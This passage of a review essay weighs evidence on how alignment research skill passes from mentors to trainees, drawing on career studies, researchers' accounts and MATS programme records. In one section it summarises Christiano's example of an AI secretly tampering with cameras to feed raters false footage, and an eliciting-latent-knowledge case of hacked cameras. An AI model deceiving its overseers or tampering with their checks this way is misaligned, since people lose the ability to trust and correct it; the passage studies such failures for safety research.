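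The two timelines match only partly, because Ma and colleagues count from graduation, whereas Ding and colleagues count from the first independent post, which in biomedicine usually follows several years of postdoctoral work. Much of the decade in which overlap was an advantage therefore comes after the prizewinners' students had caught up. The early lag also comes from comparing students of two kinds of mentor. The reconciliation depends on a different comparison, in which protégés who left their mentor's topic lagged behind those who stayed, and Ma and colleagues did not report such a lag.

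Another possibility is that the studies measured the same careers at different stages. Ding and colleagues focused on the choices people make while training. A scientist could stay close to her advisor's topic until she had her own laboratory and first grants, then spend twenty years on something else. Her success would count in favor of overlap in one study and independence in the other.

*Exaptation* (2024) proposes a career path of this kind. In evolutionary biology, exaptation occurs when a trait that evolved for one function later serves another, and the paper hypothesizes that skills passed on by mentors are repurposed in a similar way. It cites earlier evidence that scientists who switch topics frequently or explore new areas, particularly early in their careers, tend to have less impact.

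If this is right, it supports a version of the defense in which skill transfers only after long practice on the mentor's own problems. A programme of a few months would probably end well before then. Testing this would require following the same people from training to late career and recording when they left their mentor's topic and how they did afterwards.

### What straying costs, and whom

Woo and Shibayama (2026), in *Reproduction of Scientists*, come closer to such a test. In this draft paper they linked 78,102 US doctoral students to 17,010 mentors and measured how far each dissertation lay from the mentor's own research. A language model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The distance for student i is

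dᵢ = medianⱼ [1 − cos(Dᵢ, Pⱼ)]

where Dᵢ is the vector for the student's dissertation, Pⱼ is the vector for one of the mentor's papers from the eleven years up to the dissertation, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The distance is zero when the two vectors point the same way. Woo and Shibayama leave out papers that the mentor wrote with students, since these would make the pair look closer than their separate interests were. They call the average distance across all of a mentor's students "exploration", and they call the mentor and students together a "family".

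On the logarithmic scale used in the paper's charts, one standard deviation more exploration corresponds to roughly a fifth fewer papers over a mentor's career, but only about one per cent fewer for students, after allowing for how long the students kept publishing. Woo and Shibayama think mentors lose papers because students on distant topics collaborate with them less.

A mentor therefore seems to have a much stronger interest than the student in keeping the student on the mentor's topic. In alignment, a trainee who takes up the mentor's agenda helps advance it, so the mentor may sincerely recommend staying for reasons that have little to do with how well the skill transfers. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because a mentor with few active projects may have no choice but to let students find their own.

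Students whose families explored more went on to cover a wider range of topics, even after allowing for the number of papers they wrote. This could mean that early training has a lasting influence on breadth, as people who worry about inherited framings would expect, or that adventurous students choose distant dissertation topics and remain adventurous. Woo and Shibayama could not assign topics, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

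The paper describes exploration as shortening careers on average, but the effect is tiny. When exploration is measured by the family average, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When it is measured by each student's own distance, one standard deviation more exploration raises the rate of leaving by about one per cent. The paper counts a career as over when someone stops publishing, so a scientist who leaves to do excellent unpublished work at a company is counted the same as one who gives up research. The analysis also leaves out people without a usable publication record, which probably excludes many whose early attempts failed.

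The differences between fields are larger than the averages show. Woo and Shibayama measured how fast a field changes by how quickly new phrases replace old ones in its paper titles. Students from more exploratory families were less likely to stop publishing in fast-changing fields, perhaps because new areas offered them jobs, but more likely to stop in slow ones. In families with more than about four students, exploration also widened the range of topics the family covered, while in smaller families it went with a narrower range. Woo and Shibayama suspect that small families lose too many of their explorers for the breadth to last.

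Alignment is young and changes quickly, and some of its mentors have had far more than four trainees, so if the study's pattern holds there, students lose little by leaving their mentor's topic, and the field gains variety when they do. However, the study covers whole doctorates, so the students who left their mentor's topic had years of research training. It doesn't show that someone could leave a mentor's agenda after three months and do equally well.

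Over their whole careers, students who explored published slightly less than those who didn't, which also weakens the idea that independence helps later. Any late advantage must lie in the quality or recognition of their work. That is possible, since prizes are rare and paper counts are a poor guide to who will win one.

### Training or selection?

Data on economics PhDs show more clearly how much selection can distort these comparisons. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) linked about 8,000 graduates of eight elite US universities to their advisors and to their own later papers. It measured research affinity by whether a student's thesis cited an advisor's work. In the six years after graduation, students who cited an advisor published 15 per cent more papers in influential journals and 22 per cent more in the top six economics journals.

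This may not be further evidence for staying close, because able students may choose advisors who work on promising subjects. They would then cite those advisors and also publish more, whatever the advisors did for them. Angrist and Diederichs dealt with this problem by comparing whole graduating classes.

Angrist and Diederichs estimated the effects of advising from changes in each university's average student outcomes over time, because comparing students within a university can credit an advisor for the ability of the students who choose him. Suppose that all the best students at Princeton choose the same advisor, and that he has no effect on them. His students would publish more than everyone else's, but they would have published just as much under somebody else, so Princeton's average would be the same without him. If he did improve his students, the average should rise when he arrives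 and fall when he leaves.

Most of the apparent effects became uncertain. The estimate for citing an advisor was so imprecise that Angrist and Diederichs consider it uninformative. The success of an advisor's previous students had been an excellent predictor in the comparison between individuals, but its estimated effect was no longer clearly different from zero. When an advisor whose previous students had been exceptionally successful moved to a new university, the average graduate there gained little. Only the advisors' own recent research output still clearly predicted how much their students would publish.

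This evidence doesn't prove that affinity or good advising is useless, because a single advisor teaches only a small part of each class, and even a large benefit to those students would barely change the class average. But it does show that even a strong link between a mentor's record and a student's success may not measure how much the mentor contributed. The same caution applies to the studies by Ma and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues, which did more than most to remove selection effects but still compared people who had chosen one another.

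The result for advisors' own research fits the idea that students learn something from people who are currently doing good work, but what they learn need not be tacit. An active researcher also knows which data have just become available and what journal editors have recently been accepting, and could explain both in a short conversation.

Angrist and Diederichs also recorded whether students had published with an advisor by the year they graduated, and found that this made no difference to how much they published later. Ma and colleagues had found that more coauthorship was associated with less success. The two studies cover different fields, but they also measured coauthorship at different times. Angrist and Diederichs measured it before the outcome, so a long career could not lower their figure. The absence of a penalty in their results is a reason to suspect that at least part of the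 benefit of independence that Ma and colleagues found came from how they measured it.

A field experiment by Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, *Engineering Serendipity*, avoids the problem of people choosing one another, at least for brief contact. At a medical symposium, the researchers gave some of 15,817 possible pairs of scientists opportunities to meet face to face. They used badges to record who interacted, then followed the scientists' publications for six years. Sharing knowledge increased the transfer of scientific concepts between people whose interests already overlapped somewhat.

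So personal contact can spread ideas, and some common ground seems to help. But concepts that appear in someone's papers can be put into words, which makes them a poor proxy for taste or judgment. A conversation at a symposium is also very different from an apprenticeship. No comparable experiment has randomly assigned doctoral students to mentors and then measured their judgment, and students would be hard to recruit for one.

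### More than one mentor

Many life scientists have two main mentors, one for the doctorate and another for postdoctoral work. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, used this to study the effects of learning from different mentors in turn. They analysed 18,856 scientists, mostly in neuroscience and neighbouring fields, and compared the wording of the abstracts that each scientist and both mentors had published by the end of the training, excluding papers they had written together. They counted scientists as successful if they went on to train at least one student or postdoc, which usually requires a stable research position. By this measure, 60 per cent of the scientists did not succeed.

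Liénard and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to succeed if their two mentors worked on dissimilar topics, and also if their own work resembled each mentor's. They conclude that the most successful trainees combine expertise from different sources. If they are right, trainees benefit from learning from several masters in turn.

The fuller statistical model supports a more limited conclusion. When all the factors were considered together, similarity to the doctoral mentor did not improve the prediction and was dropped. Having dissimilar mentors still helped, as did working on subjects close to the postdoctoral mentor's. That combination could equally describe someone who integrated two kinds of expertise or someone who left the first mentor's subject for the second's. The number of people each mentor had trained was also a better predictor than how much the two mentors differed.

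Selection is a serious problem here too. Someone who gets a postdoc in an unfamiliar specialty has persuaded a laboratory to take a chance on her, and she may be more capable or more determined than someone who stays in her own. Everyone in the sample had also finished a doctorate and found a postdoc, so the study provides no evidence about people for whom a broad education came too early.

Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Success again meant training students of one's own. Scientists with several doctoral supervisors did better than those with one. But when the supervisors had different expertise, their students were more likely to train many people and also more likely to train none. Wuestman and colleagues call diverse mentorship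 a high-risk, high-gain strategy because attempts to combine unrelated expertise often fail.

A trainee has only one career, so they may sensibly avoid that risk and prefer a single agenda with a predictable job at the end. A field with hundreds of trainees can benefit even if some fail, as long as a few of the others find a combination nobody had tried. Employers and funders who want this variety may have to reduce the consequences of failure for trainees, for example by supporting them through a second apprenticeship.

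Neither study measured tacit knowledge, and having two mentors brings other advantages, such as two sets of contacts and two references. Even so, both studies are evidence against the idea that a newcomer needs to learn everything from one exceptional person, though not against a small pool of mentors, as long as trainees can move between them.

### How many students one mentor can take

The defense would be weaker if students did worse when their mentor took on many of them, and there are signs that they do. Ma and colleagues found that protégés were less successful when their mentor had more students, which they attribute to each student getting less attention. Woo and Shibayama found that students from larger academic families published slightly less and stopped publishing sooner. They suggest that these students get less of the mentor's time and may also compete with one another for the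 same jobs.

In economics, by contrast, Angrist and Diederichs found that students of very busy advisors did not publish less than other students. At the universities they studied, the busiest 10 per cent of advisors accounted for about half of all advising relationships, while the less busy half of advisors handled fewer than 10 per cent of graduates. Publications per student didn't fall in larger graduating classes either, as each additional student added about one and a half papers in influential journals, close to the average for all students.

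One reason may be that most economics students have more than one advisor, so they can get help elsewhere when one is busy. They also tend not to need daily access to an advisor's laboratory to write their theses. An alignment fellowship, with its few hours of mentor contact, may be closer to economics advising than to a laboratory apprenticeship.

The economics data therefore show that a field can concentrate its training heavily without obvious harm to students' output, but not that it needs to. Angrist and Diederichs found little firm evidence that advisors with many successful students make their next student more successful, so many of those students might have done just as well with a competent, research-active advisor who had only a few successful students.

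## Practitioners' accounts: taste, craft and conceptual judgment in alignment

Career records show who trained with whom and what they published, but not what they learned from each other. Several alignment researchers have described this firsthand, including how they choose projects, catch their own errors and weigh arguments, and what they think a mentor adds. Most of them are mentors or former trainees, so they know the work well but also have reasons to think that their own kind of training matters.

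### Taste and slow feedback

In 2025, the MATS mentor Neel Nanda gave a detailed account of research taste. He includes choosing a problem, which is the most visible part, but also noticing which odd result deserves more work, designing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, and recognising which finding readers most need to hear about. In each case, a researcher has to decide without an obvious way to find the right answer.

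Nanda says taste has four ingredients. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too neat. In interpretability, a conceptual framework means knowing how language models work inside and what each technique can reveal. Researchers also need a strategic picture of which problems matter and what others have tried, and enough conviction to keep going when results disappoint. Nanda warns that conviction usually comes well before good judgment, so beginners are often sure of bad ideas, and he thinks watching one fail helps them a lot.

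Of the components of research taste that Nanda describes, only intuition is clearly tacit. He says the conceptual framework and the strategic picture are much easier to learn than intuition, from papers as well as from experts, and he treats conviction as largely a matter of personality. A good part of what researchers call taste is therefore knowledge that a mentor could write down. He also thinks a strong framework sharpens intuition, so someone who has read widely may need less help developing it.

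Nanda explains the slowness by comparing a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with examples. Designing an experiment produces an example within hours or days. It may take months to learn whether a project was a good choice, and if it failed, the researcher still has to work out whether the cause was bad judgment, bad execution or bad luck.

A mentor speeds up learning by giving early verdicts. Working alone resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system acts many times before it gets a reward, while a mentor supplies labelled examples. Nanda advises trainees to predict their mentor's answer before asking, to study any difference, and to repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words until they have it right. Paraphrasing works only for reasons the mentor can state, but by predicting answers a trainee may also learn to match verdicts that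 neither of them can explain. This would pass on tacit skill in the full sense, even if the two worked in different buildings.

The researcher who writes as L Rudolf L, a former MATS trainee, estimates that mentors can give feedback about 7,000 times faster than large machine-learning experiments. Such an experiment might take a month to set up and run, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour. He infers that mentorship is most valuable where natural feedback is worst, which is close to the defense's central claim. But his estimate doesn't account for how often the mentor is right.

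L Rudolf L also shows why a small advantage in taste can look like a huge difference in ability. Suppose a proof takes four steps. Someone who picks the right move 80 per cent of the time succeeds in 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, of attempts, while someone who picks it 60 per cent of the time succeeds in 13 per cent. The calculation assumes that one wrong move ruins the attempt. Researchers who notice mistakes and go back will do better, so the real gap may be smaller. During his master's degree, L Rudolf L watched a professor solve in fifteen minutes a problem he had struggled with for hours. A trainee in that position may still be seeing a modest advantage repeated over several steps.

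Nanda says that taste often translates poorly from other fields. He tells people with a research background elsewhere to expect to relearn at least some of their instincts in interpretability, but hopes they will do so faster than a beginner. If he is right, part of what carries over is an ability to learn from feedback, even though particular preferences have to change. Preferences can also go out of date within a field. Nanda now considers some of his earlier work on toy models a fad and has changed his agenda, so a trainee who had copied his choice of projects would have learned preferences he no longer holds.

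### Practising taste with less help

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, defines taste more narrowly than Nanda, as the ability to choose good problems. He agrees with Nanda about why it is hard to learn. Testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah's exercises are meant to provide far more feedback, though of much lower quality.

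Olah's first exercise still needs a mentor, who rates each idea on a list the trainee has written from one to ten, and the two then discuss where they disagree. For exercises without a mentor, he suggests watching what happens when somebody else tries an idea you have had, asking researchers how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why a few people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. He also asks readers to criticise their own taste and that of the people around them.

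For a trainee, watching others try his ideas has an advantage over asking a mentor, because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But researchers seldom publish projects that went nowhere, so he will hear about the ideas that worked and may conclude that most of his ideas are good.

Olah warns readers that their collaborators and advisors probably have a strong influence on their taste. To counter inherited framings, he asks readers to find a neighbouring school of researchers with different taste and state the strongest version of its view. This may work better than telling trainees not to defer, because a competent rival can expose an assumption that everyone around the trainee shares. The exercise requires the field to have such a school.

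Olah also warns against becoming too attached to one research direction. Many researchers start on a problem through circumstance more than choice and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing the most promising alternatives and asking which they would choose if they were starting again. This exercise would clearly suit fellows who joined whichever mentor accepted them.

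A mentor can prevent a student from developing taste. Olah has met doctoral students who change their interests to suit their advisor, sometimes even when the advisor has told them to work on whatever they like. They end up with compromise ideas and get little practice at judging which ideas are good. He recommends that they either move to a group that shares their interests or temporarily adopt their current group's interests and try to exercise good taste within those.

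Two researchers who responded to Olah went much further. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher, said that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that his best work had struck others as useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to established researchers at all, partly because those researchers have their own agendas. Olah saw some truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be offering tips on research taste.

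Olah believes that practices like these improved his own taste and helped the occasional person he mentored or managed. This is modest evidence, and he doesn't overstate it, but it shows that an experienced interpretability researcher thought trainees could practise part of the skill from a page of instructions.

### One small experiment

Harry Collins gives five reasons why writing may fail to convey knowledge: people conceal it or leave it out for lack of space, they misjudge which details others need, they can show it but not describe it, they don't realise that something they do matters, or nobody can put it into words. A struggling beginner may not be able to tell these reasons apart, but only the last is a problem that a better manual couldn't solve.

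Nanda sets beginners an exercise with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that runs on modest hardware. As the model processes text, it holds a list of 768 numbers for each token, a word or piece of a word, and updates the list at every layer. The hypothesis is that the difference between happy and sad text corresponds to a direction in this 768-dimensional space. If so, shifting the numbers in that direction should make the model's writing happier.

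A trainee can learn the full hypothesis from a guide but is less likely to learn whether it is still worth a paper. Nanda notes that newcomers who catch up by reading often start on lines of work that experienced people have quietly given up, because the papers remain and the loss of interest is hard to see. Journals leave out this kind of knowledge. A mentor can supply it in a sentence, and Nanda has published some of it in a list of fads.

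To find the direction, the trainee has another language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small, and records the numbers at a middle layer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

v = mean(h_happy) − mean(h_sad)

where h is the list of numbers the model holds at that layer. The trainee then lets GPT-2 Small continue some new prompts while changing its internal state to

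h′ = h + αv

where α sets how hard to push. A second language model rates how happy the results seem, and the trainee checks whether the ratings rise.

Overlooking either of two details can ruin this step. The first token of a prompt often has unusually large and strange values, so the trainee should leave it out of the averages. The effect also depends heavily on α, so one has to try many values. An expert who drops the first token automatically might not think to mention it, which fits Collins's case of experts misjudging what others need to know. Nanda did mention it in a footnote, so anyone who reads the footnote can avoid the error without his help.

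No list of such details is complete, though. In another of Nanda's examples, the wrong text format makes a chat model slightly worse and corrupts the results without any obvious sign. A mentor who looks at the trainee's code can pick out the two warnings that matter from the fifty in the manual. This is useful, but it means applying explicit knowledge to a particular case, and a patient colleague who had read the same manual could do much of it.

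Choosing α calls for a different sort of help. If α is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the output turns to nonsense. In between, the text is odd but arguably cheerful, and the trainee has to judge when a larger α is damaging the output rather than steering it. That difference is easier to show than to define. A mentor could point to an output that has gone wrong, but a page of labelled outputs could also show the difference, so knowledge that can only be shown doesn't always require a mentor to be present.

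The next step is a baseline, the result of the simplest alternative method. Nanda says that anyone who wants others to use a steering vector should show that it beats changing the prompt. GPT-2 Small wasn't built to follow instructions, so the fair comparison here might be a cheerful opening sentence. A beginner can easily weaken the comparison by accident, spending an afternoon tuning α and a minute writing the sentence, then honestly reporting that steering worked better. The written rule is to put comparable effort into both, but people who break it often don't notice. A mentor can find out by asking how many sentences the beginner tried.

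Suppose steering still wins. The ratings may have risen because any large disturbance makes the text more excitable, or because the second model mistakes strange writing for enthusiasm. To check, the trainee can replace v with a random direction of the same length:

h′ = h + α‖v‖u

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and u is a random vector of length one. If the ratings rise just as much, the direction had nothing to do with happiness. The trainee should also read outputs chosen at random, since the best few will make almost any method look good.

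Nanda mentions a published method called RMU that went wrong in a similar way. RMU was meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, and its developers believed it relied on a meaningful direction. Follow-up work found that the method worked by adding a vector so large that it broke the model, and that a random vector did just as well. The developers were not beginners working alone, yet it took a later study to catch the mistake, as Polanyi's picture of scientists checking their neighbours' work would suggest.

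It is fairly easy to learn that one should look for other explanations. L Rudolf L asked several researchers about beginners' tendency to read too much into their results. They typically said that many people become suspicious enough after one round of peer review, and that others are suspicious from the start. Thinking of the explanation that matters in a new experiment is much harder. Nanda calls experiment design a deep skill and isn't sure how to teach it except through experience, though he recommends studying the experiments in papers one admires. This is probably the best candidate in the exercise for Collins's last category.

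Mentors see little of the work as it happens. In an hour or two of contact a week, a MATS mentor mostly hears a description of the experiment and looks at some plots. When Nanda began supervising, he was nevertheless very surprised by how much a weekly check-in could help. He thinks one of the most valuable things he does for scholars is to press them to abandon a failing direction. This takes some judgment, but it may also help that the mentor is less attached to the project.

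Nanda publishes recordings of himself doing research. Beginners can see how quickly he works, and he suggests making a new plot every few minutes when experiments are short enough. One recording can reach thousands of people, so newcomers can see good work even when experts are scarce, but watching it doesn't give them feedback on what they have missed in their own plots.

By September 2025 Nanda was advising beginners to get some of that correction from language models, which he thought were often better than novices but not usually better than experts. Because the models' feedback tended to be flattering, he suggested pretending that someone else had written the work and wanted harsh criticism. He had noticed a striking improvement in his scholars over about six months and attributed a good chunk of it to better coding models. The scholars may also have been stronger to begin with, but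 on his account at least some of the improvement did not come from mentors or written instructions.

### Conceptual judgment on paper

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has worked on problems that experiments can't yet settle. *My research methodology* describes his search for training methods that would prevent "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He wants a method that works in the worst plausible case, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. He therefore alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails.

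In Christiano's first example, an AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the AI chooses actions that lead to highly rated videos. In the failure story, the AI discovers a way to tamper with the cameras that no human viewer could detect, then shows people convincing but false footage. Christiano rejects the algorithm because this story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, though he isn't certain it would happen.

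Sometimes the story of how a proposal could fail is itself flawed. Christiano considered a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand, and imagined that an AI might instead predict everything by simulating atoms. He then saw that this was impossible as described, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. But the AI might still reason with simplified concepts that were alien to people, so the original difficulty returned.

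Finding the contradiction that corrected Christiano's first version took no experiment, and a student who knew some computer science could have found it without a mentor. Conceptual work therefore has some feedback of its own. Christiano thinks this feedback can come faster than feedback from experiments, because inventing one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

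However, the method depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the approach but asked how Christiano knew when a failure story was compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible. Ben Pace, who reviewed the post, praised it for making clear which parts were technical and which were judgment calls. In his view, the judgment calls included what makes a story plausible, an algorithm sufficiently precise or an approach doomed. He wasn't sure he accepted even the first step of Christiano's research.

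One reader tested his understanding by inventing a version of the camera example in which dim-witted goblins train an AI to assemble furniture. The AI steals finished furniture from the next office while the cameras are off, and the goblins reward it because they think it created the furniture by magic. He asked whether this was a reasonable interpretation. He had understood enough from the written account to produce a new example, which Kuhn would consider the test of having learned something, but he still wanted someone with better judgment to tell him whether it resembled the original in the right way.

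Mark Xu has described theoretical research in more detail and says most of his account came from extensive conversations with Christiano. A researcher decides what an algorithm should do in realistic cases, turns this into requirements for simpler cases, proposes an algorithm that meets them, and looks for cases where it does the wrong thing. Xu expects to move between these activities every day or two and would start to worry after about three days on one.

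One of his examples concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its overseers can't check. Two cameras watch a diamond. Each shows a diamond if the diamond is there, or if someone has hacked that camera:

x = d OR h₁

y = d OR h₂

Here x and y are what the cameras show, d means that the diamond is present, and h₁ and h₂ mean that someone has hacked the first or second camera. An honest report would track d. A report that merely checked whether both cameras showed a diamond would be wrong if the diamond was gone and someone had hacked both. Now suppose that a single hack, h, always affects both cameras:

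x = d OR h

y = d OR h

The diamond and the hack now play identical roles, so no rule based only on these formulas can distinguish them. A student can verify this on paper, but not what to conclude from it. Honest reporting may be impossible in such cases, or the formulas may leave out some feature of a real AI that would distinguish a diamond from a hack. Xu advises returning to the realistic case and asking whether it still seems solvable and, if so, what the simple version lacks.

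Xu argues that a researcher who can intuitively solve every case must be reliably following some algorithm, and that the job is to sharpen the intuition until the researcher can extract that algorithm. On this view, theoretical alignment research largely consists of turning tacit judgment into explicit rules. Polanyi could agree that the rule exists, since his cyclist follows one without knowing it, but he would be less confident that she could find it by reflecting on how she rides.

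Yet for two of his four stages, Xu says that good examples would need too much context to write down. Someone who had taken part in the conversations with Christiano would already have that context. This is a practical reason to value direct contact, and possibly a strong one when few people have time to write. It doesn't make the knowledge inexpressible, because a longer document might supply the context.

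### When a mentor's approval is the feedback

A student who reasons badly from a set of assumptions can find the mistake by running into a formal contradiction. Contradictions are much less help in judging whether the assumptions are good or the work is worth doing, and on those questions a mentor's approval may be the only feedback the student gets.

If a trainee spends a month asking what a concept is and ends it with better questions but no algorithm, one mentor might warn them and another might encourage them. By Xu's standards the month went badly, because he wants concrete examples or algorithms on a timescale of days and weeks. He advises researchers to go to great lengths to avoid "things that smell like philosophy". *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by a researcher who writes as TsviBT, recommends asking what a concept is and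 dwelling on fundamental questions for as long as it takes.

Xu says he is describing one way to do one type of research, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But a trainee with only one of them as a mentor would hear only one verdict and would probably take it as a judgment of his ability. A reader of Xu's account objected that Darwin took about a year to get from understanding artificial selection to natural selection, with no obvious units of progress along the way. Darwin turned out to be right, but his example doesn't much help a mentor who has to decide now whether a trainee is close to an insight or stuck.

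A simple equation shows why more feedback may not fix this. Let a mentor's rating of idea i be

rᵢ = qᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

where qᵢ is the idea's actual quality, bᵢ is the error that comes from the mentor's framing, and eᵢ is random error. Olah's exchange of quality for quantity deals well with random error, because it tends to average out over many ratings. It does nothing about an error that always favours the same type of idea. A trainee who becomes perfect at predicting the mentor's considered ratings has learned q + b, and nothing in the ratings can tell him how much of it is b.

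An experiment can show that a highly rated idea fails, as the random vector can in the steering exercise. A second mentor with a different framing can reveal only that at least one of the two mentors is wrong. A second mentor from the same lineage may share the first one's error and make the trainee more confident in it. Because feedback on conceptual judgment is weak, a mentor is more useful there, but relying on only one is also more dangerous.

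Experienced researchers continue to disagree about framings. Christiano originally described egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. One commenter objected that it was the default result of optimising for almost anything, and another said it seemed entirely natural. Christiano changed the wording because people found it misleading, but he still felt fine about what he had said. They all knew how to tell a failure story, yet they disagreed about how surprising failure would be.

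There is some evidence that framings don't pass on easily. One research leader reports that he tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and failed. He thinks each new person with an intuition to follow is likely to head off in a new direction. If so, the rival worry that mentors reproduce their own framing may be overstated, at least for people strong enough to lead. But mentors may also be less able to pass on the intuition that makes their own work succeed, which would weaken the defense. The people he describes may have formed their intuitions before he met them, so his experience is weaker evidence about beginners.

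A beginner who works without a mentor still has no experiment to check his framing against. He has to rely on his own approval, and his framing may be just as wrong as a mentor's and much less tested. L Rudolf L describes two ways newcomers go wrong. A deferential newcomer thinks research skill is so mysterious that he must spend years in an old institution until it certifies him. An overconfident one has read some essays, can write code and has a technical degree, and sees no reason why research should be difficult. L Rudolf L has some sympathy for overconfidence, since many good programmers taught themselves by trying things and failing, but he doubts that this works as well in research, where failure is harder to recognise.

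TsviBT worries much more about deference. He thinks newcomers already defer on many important questions without noticing, and that the most harmful deference is on background assumptions that determine what they investigate. He doesn't think they can get the understanding they need from books either, so he recommends reading a little and then working out the rest. His main exercise is to propose a complete design for a safe AI, find the fundamental reason it can't work, and repeat this five or ten times as often as one otherwise would.

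TsviBT still sees a use for mentors, but wants them to give motivated trainees firm advice that is as abstract as possible. He compares this to a climbing coach who suggests trying more varied methods instead of saying where to put a foot. Such advice might speed up a trainee's thinking while passing on less of the mentor's view of the problem, but it would also pass on less of the detailed correction that made the steering experiment reliable. Even the most abstract advice can carry a framing. In his own exercise, for example, TsviBT assumes that researchers learn more by starting from complete designs than from components. He says he has tried to mentor a number of people, "with unknown success".

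Wentworth took on an apprentice because he thought many research skills were illegible, but he has also written for people who plan to do without an apprenticeship. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* tells them to expect no standard template and to chart their own research agenda, which he considers a large advantage for the right sort of person. He acknowledges that some people enter the field through mentorship. Elsewhere he argues that people usually start making progress on the hard parts of alignment by noticing a resemblance to something they already know and borrowing the tools that worked there, so he values physics postdocs for the amount of applied mathematics they know. On this view, part of conceptual judgment comes from a broad technical education, and far more people can provide that in physics departments than in alignment.

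### What researchers can know about their own training

If a skill is tacit, the people who have it can't reliably explain how they acquired it. They can report the advice they remember, but not what they picked up without noticing. They may credit a mentor's remark for an improvement that came from six months of practice, or believe they developed a habit through their own practice when they copied it from the mentor.

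Success also makes it hard to recall earlier confusion accurately. Christiano says that what an AI would have to do to be safe in the worst case now feels "super obvious" to him but was murky in 2016 and 2017. He says he had to work through many examples to understand it clearly. He could check his memory against a public record he had kept of his thinking. Many researchers have no such record, and might honestly describe an idea that took them two years as a simple insight.

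People also cannot observe the career they would have had under other arrangements. Nanda calls a good mentor an incredible accelerator and thinks academia works partly because doctoral students learn as apprentices. He has no doctorate, and believes trying to get one would have made his career far less successful. Both beliefs could be true, since a doctorate involves much besides a supervisor, but each relies on a comparison with a career he hasn't observed.

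Agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it appears. L Rudolf L based his account on blog posts, conversations, his own experience, and structured interviews with three researchers, including Nanda. He and Nanda both refer readers to Olah's exercises. When all three say that taste develops slowly and that a mentor's verdict can quickly provide what would otherwise take months of work, they are partly repeating one another. L Rudolf L reports the common belief that people rarely do great research without having trained under a great researcher, but doubts that good statistics on this exist. The study by Ma and colleagues comes closest to providing them, but it couldn't fully separate the effects of training from those of selection.

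Testimony is better evidence about what experts can put into words. Readers can see that Nanda's warning about the first token is explicit, and can try it themselves, without trusting his memory. Each such warning leaves one less thing that a newcomer could learn only from a person, and a critic of the defense can count these warnings. The things that remain are harder to count, because an expert who can't describe a skill may also fail to mention that he has it.

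Statements that run against a writer's interests also deserve extra weight. Nanda recruits trainees for his own MATS stream, so he has a reason to present good mentors as rare and valuable. Yet he warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have bad taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. He also tells newcomers to approach researchers who will have time for them instead of the most famous ones. He may only mean that famous researchers are often too busy to reply, but the advice would make little sense if he thought only a few people could teach the craft.

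## Programme records: what surveys of alignment trainees show

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wrote in reply to a report by the consultancy Arb Research that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires apprenticeship, "including illegible knowledge transfer", with scarce mentors. He also credited community support and a curriculum. MATS has surveyed its trainees and mentors over several cohorts, so its records can show how much of the programme resembles an apprenticeship and whether mentors are scarce.

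### How the fellowship works

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, divides its work into broad tracks, such as theory or empirical research, and each track into streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each stream has a defining research agenda and one or more mentors who lead it. An applicant who picks a mentor therefore also picks an agenda, which makes it hard to tell later whether a fellow absorbed the mentor's craft, the agenda's framing or both.

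The winter 2027 MATS programme will last twelve weeks at 40 hours a week. The promised minimum of one hour a week with a mentor amounts to 12 of 480 working hours. According to MATS, scholars (as it then called its fellows) in the ten-week research phase of winter 2023–24 reported a median of two hours of mentor contact a week and a mean of three.

Fellows also get a research manager, a staff member who meets most fellows and mentors weekly and helps with planning and obstacles. The role grew out of a trial with the mentor Ethan Perez in autumn 2023. Each week, a staff member asked each of his scholars how the project was going and what was holding it up, then sent Perez a summary. Perez said the summaries provided almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. By the end of the following winter, all the mentors who answered the survey thought they could have given some of this help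 themselves, but 57 per cent said they probably wouldn't have spent the time.

So part of a mentor's work is project management, which someone with less research taste can take over. This weakens the defense because the mentor's tacit skill explains less of a fellow's progress, but it also supports the defense because a skilled mentor can take on more people. The substitution has limits, since 40 per cent of mentors with a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

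After the main programme, fellows can apply for a six- or twelve-month extension. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. About 80 per cent of recent applicants received one. Mentors are less involved during the extension. MATS reported that scholars in the four-month extension of spring 2024 valued the time to finish experiments, and one of them said she could collaborate more with people in other streams.

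Publication counts in MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* allow a rough comparison between people who stopped after the main programme and those who went on to the extension.

| Cohort | Published after main programme only | Published after extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
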